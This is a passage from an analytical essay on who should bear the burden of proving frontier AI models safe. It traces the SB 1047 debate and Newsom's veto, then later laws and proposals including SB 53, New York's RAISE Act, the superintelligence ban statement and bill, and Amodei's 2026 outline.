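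Bengio made a similar case in *Fortune* on 15 August, in an article that Wiener's office had helped to arrange. He wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", as nobody accepts this for medicines or aircraft. Yet he also praised SB 1047 for relying on developers' own risk assessments. Outside audits and the threat of a lawsuit would have made those assessments more trustworthy, but developers would still have made the first assessment themselves. Bengio noted that the requirements closely resembled the promises companies had made at Seoul, which the bill would have turned into legal duties.

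By then, supporters were defending the bill by denying that it demanded proof. Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the standard was now reasonable care and that no one "ever has to ‘prove’ anything". This was true of the final text if "prove" meant showing that a model was safe before releasing it.

### Testing the opponents' claims

Fei-Fei Li became one of the bill's best-known opponents when *Fortune* published her article *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024) on 6 August. In passages that Marcus quoted in *Dear Fei-Fei*, Li argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable if somebody misused a model, and that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every possible use.

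California's SB 1047 proposed to hold developers liable for breaching their duties, and a customer's misuse of a model did not by itself show a breach. The final text also excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled, and harms from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. These exclusions resembled the "marginal risk" test that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed for open models. The bill did not cover novice coders, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. By August 2024, anyone who adapted such a model had obligations only if they spent more than $10 million on computing power to do so.

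Li had better grounds for worrying about open models. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which is impossible once other people have downloaded copies. The June text limited this duty to copies and variants "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings thought this wording could have caused the confusion. Wiener fixed it in August by applying the limit to covered models as well.

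Even so, the final bill could have discouraged companies from releasing powerful models openly. Brookings reported that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that relied on such safeguards to make a dangerous model acceptable would have struggled to show that an open release was reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI thought the duties in an early version of the bill would substantially reduce the risks, but also warned that they might inhibit open development.

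Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur and investor, objected to the term "hazardous capability". In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, he argued that the term might make companies liable if people used their models to cause enormous damage. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus quoted Ng as saying that it is "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure" that nobody uses their model this way.

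The bill never required developers to ensure that a general-purpose model would never contribute to such damage, which Ng rightly said nobody could do. Even under the February version, a developer could release a model with a hazardous capability if its safeguards left no unreasonable risk. Ng's objection applied better to the exemption, which depended on ruling out the capability. The committee removed both the exemption and the term "hazardous capability" in June.

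Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill. He argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not its research and development. SB 1047 did regulate development, because it would have imposed duties on developers before a model had any users, but those duties would not necessarily have stopped development. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of 2024 used about a tenth of the computing power that would have brought them under the bill.

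Brookings thought that false claims that developers would have to prove every use safe had probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the text. It also thought the new standard probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, each by at least three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

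Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons in his message to the Senate. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

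The text of SB 1047 supports the objection about small models. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's computing-power threshold, but it could not have removed the $100 million minimum cost. The agency could therefore have done nothing under the bill about a dangerous biology model built for $5 million. This would have been a reason to widen the bill, but most of its opponents thought it already covered too much.

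Newsom's point about basic functions is less convincing. A large model that summarises emails can also answer questions about viruses, so its developer can't judge the danger from its email summaries alone. The bill therefore regulated the model as a whole. It was also aimed at mass casualties and comparable disasters, so errors in ordinary tasks would rarely have mattered under the bill.

He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But he insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of how AI systems were developing. He did not mention who should have to prove a model safe, but in practice his standard put a burden on the people who wanted the law.

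Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom proposed a group of researchers led by Li to help write new rules, and that Li's own AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

### What legislators enacted afterwards

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 53, also by Wiener. Wiener's office said it put into effect the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom had convened. The law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the earlier veto.

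SB 53 does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, publish information about its assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and follow its published framework. If its tests are inconclusive, it can report this truthfully and release the model, unless its framework forbids that. The developer therefore has a burden of production, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone before releasing the model.

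New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As with the final version of SB 1047, the state would have had to prove a violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. It now mainly requires safety plans, disclosure and incident reports, and it doesn't make developers prove in advance that a model is safe either.

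The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not require official approval before each release.

These laws could still make it more practical to impose a burden of proof later. If a company publishes its safety methods and reports its failures, regulators can learn which evidence is reliable. Having to publish its reasoning may also make a company more careful. But a disclosure law depends on someone outside the company to notice a weak argument and act on it, often after the model is in use.

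### Bans, pauses and a power to block

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

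This puts the whole burden on whoever wants to build such a system. The standard is higher than in SB 1047, since a company could satisfy a regulator and still fail to persuade most scientists. Even a convincing proof would not be enough if the public remained opposed. Like the institute's 2023 letter, the statement names no judge, so it is unclear who would decide that a consensus existed.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under a ban of this kind, a developer's liability depends mainly on whether its system falls into the forbidden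 class, which the government would have to prove in an ordinary prosecution or lawsuit. Proving that a superintelligent system was harmless would not help the developer unless the law also let it apply for permission.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reported that Sanders, in a Senate speech, again called for a pause and a ban.

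Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to be weakened in 2024. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

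Under this outline, the developer would have to produce evidence, but the government could block the training only if it decided that the training was too risky. The burden of proof would therefore fall mainly on the state, unless legislators let officials block training whenever a company failed to show that it was safe. Like the delay that the London scientists had proposed, the waiting period leaves open whether a company may proceed when the time runs out. If it may, officials who have not finished their review by day 90 would lose their chance to object.

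Amodei's plan was still a proposal in early December. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture".
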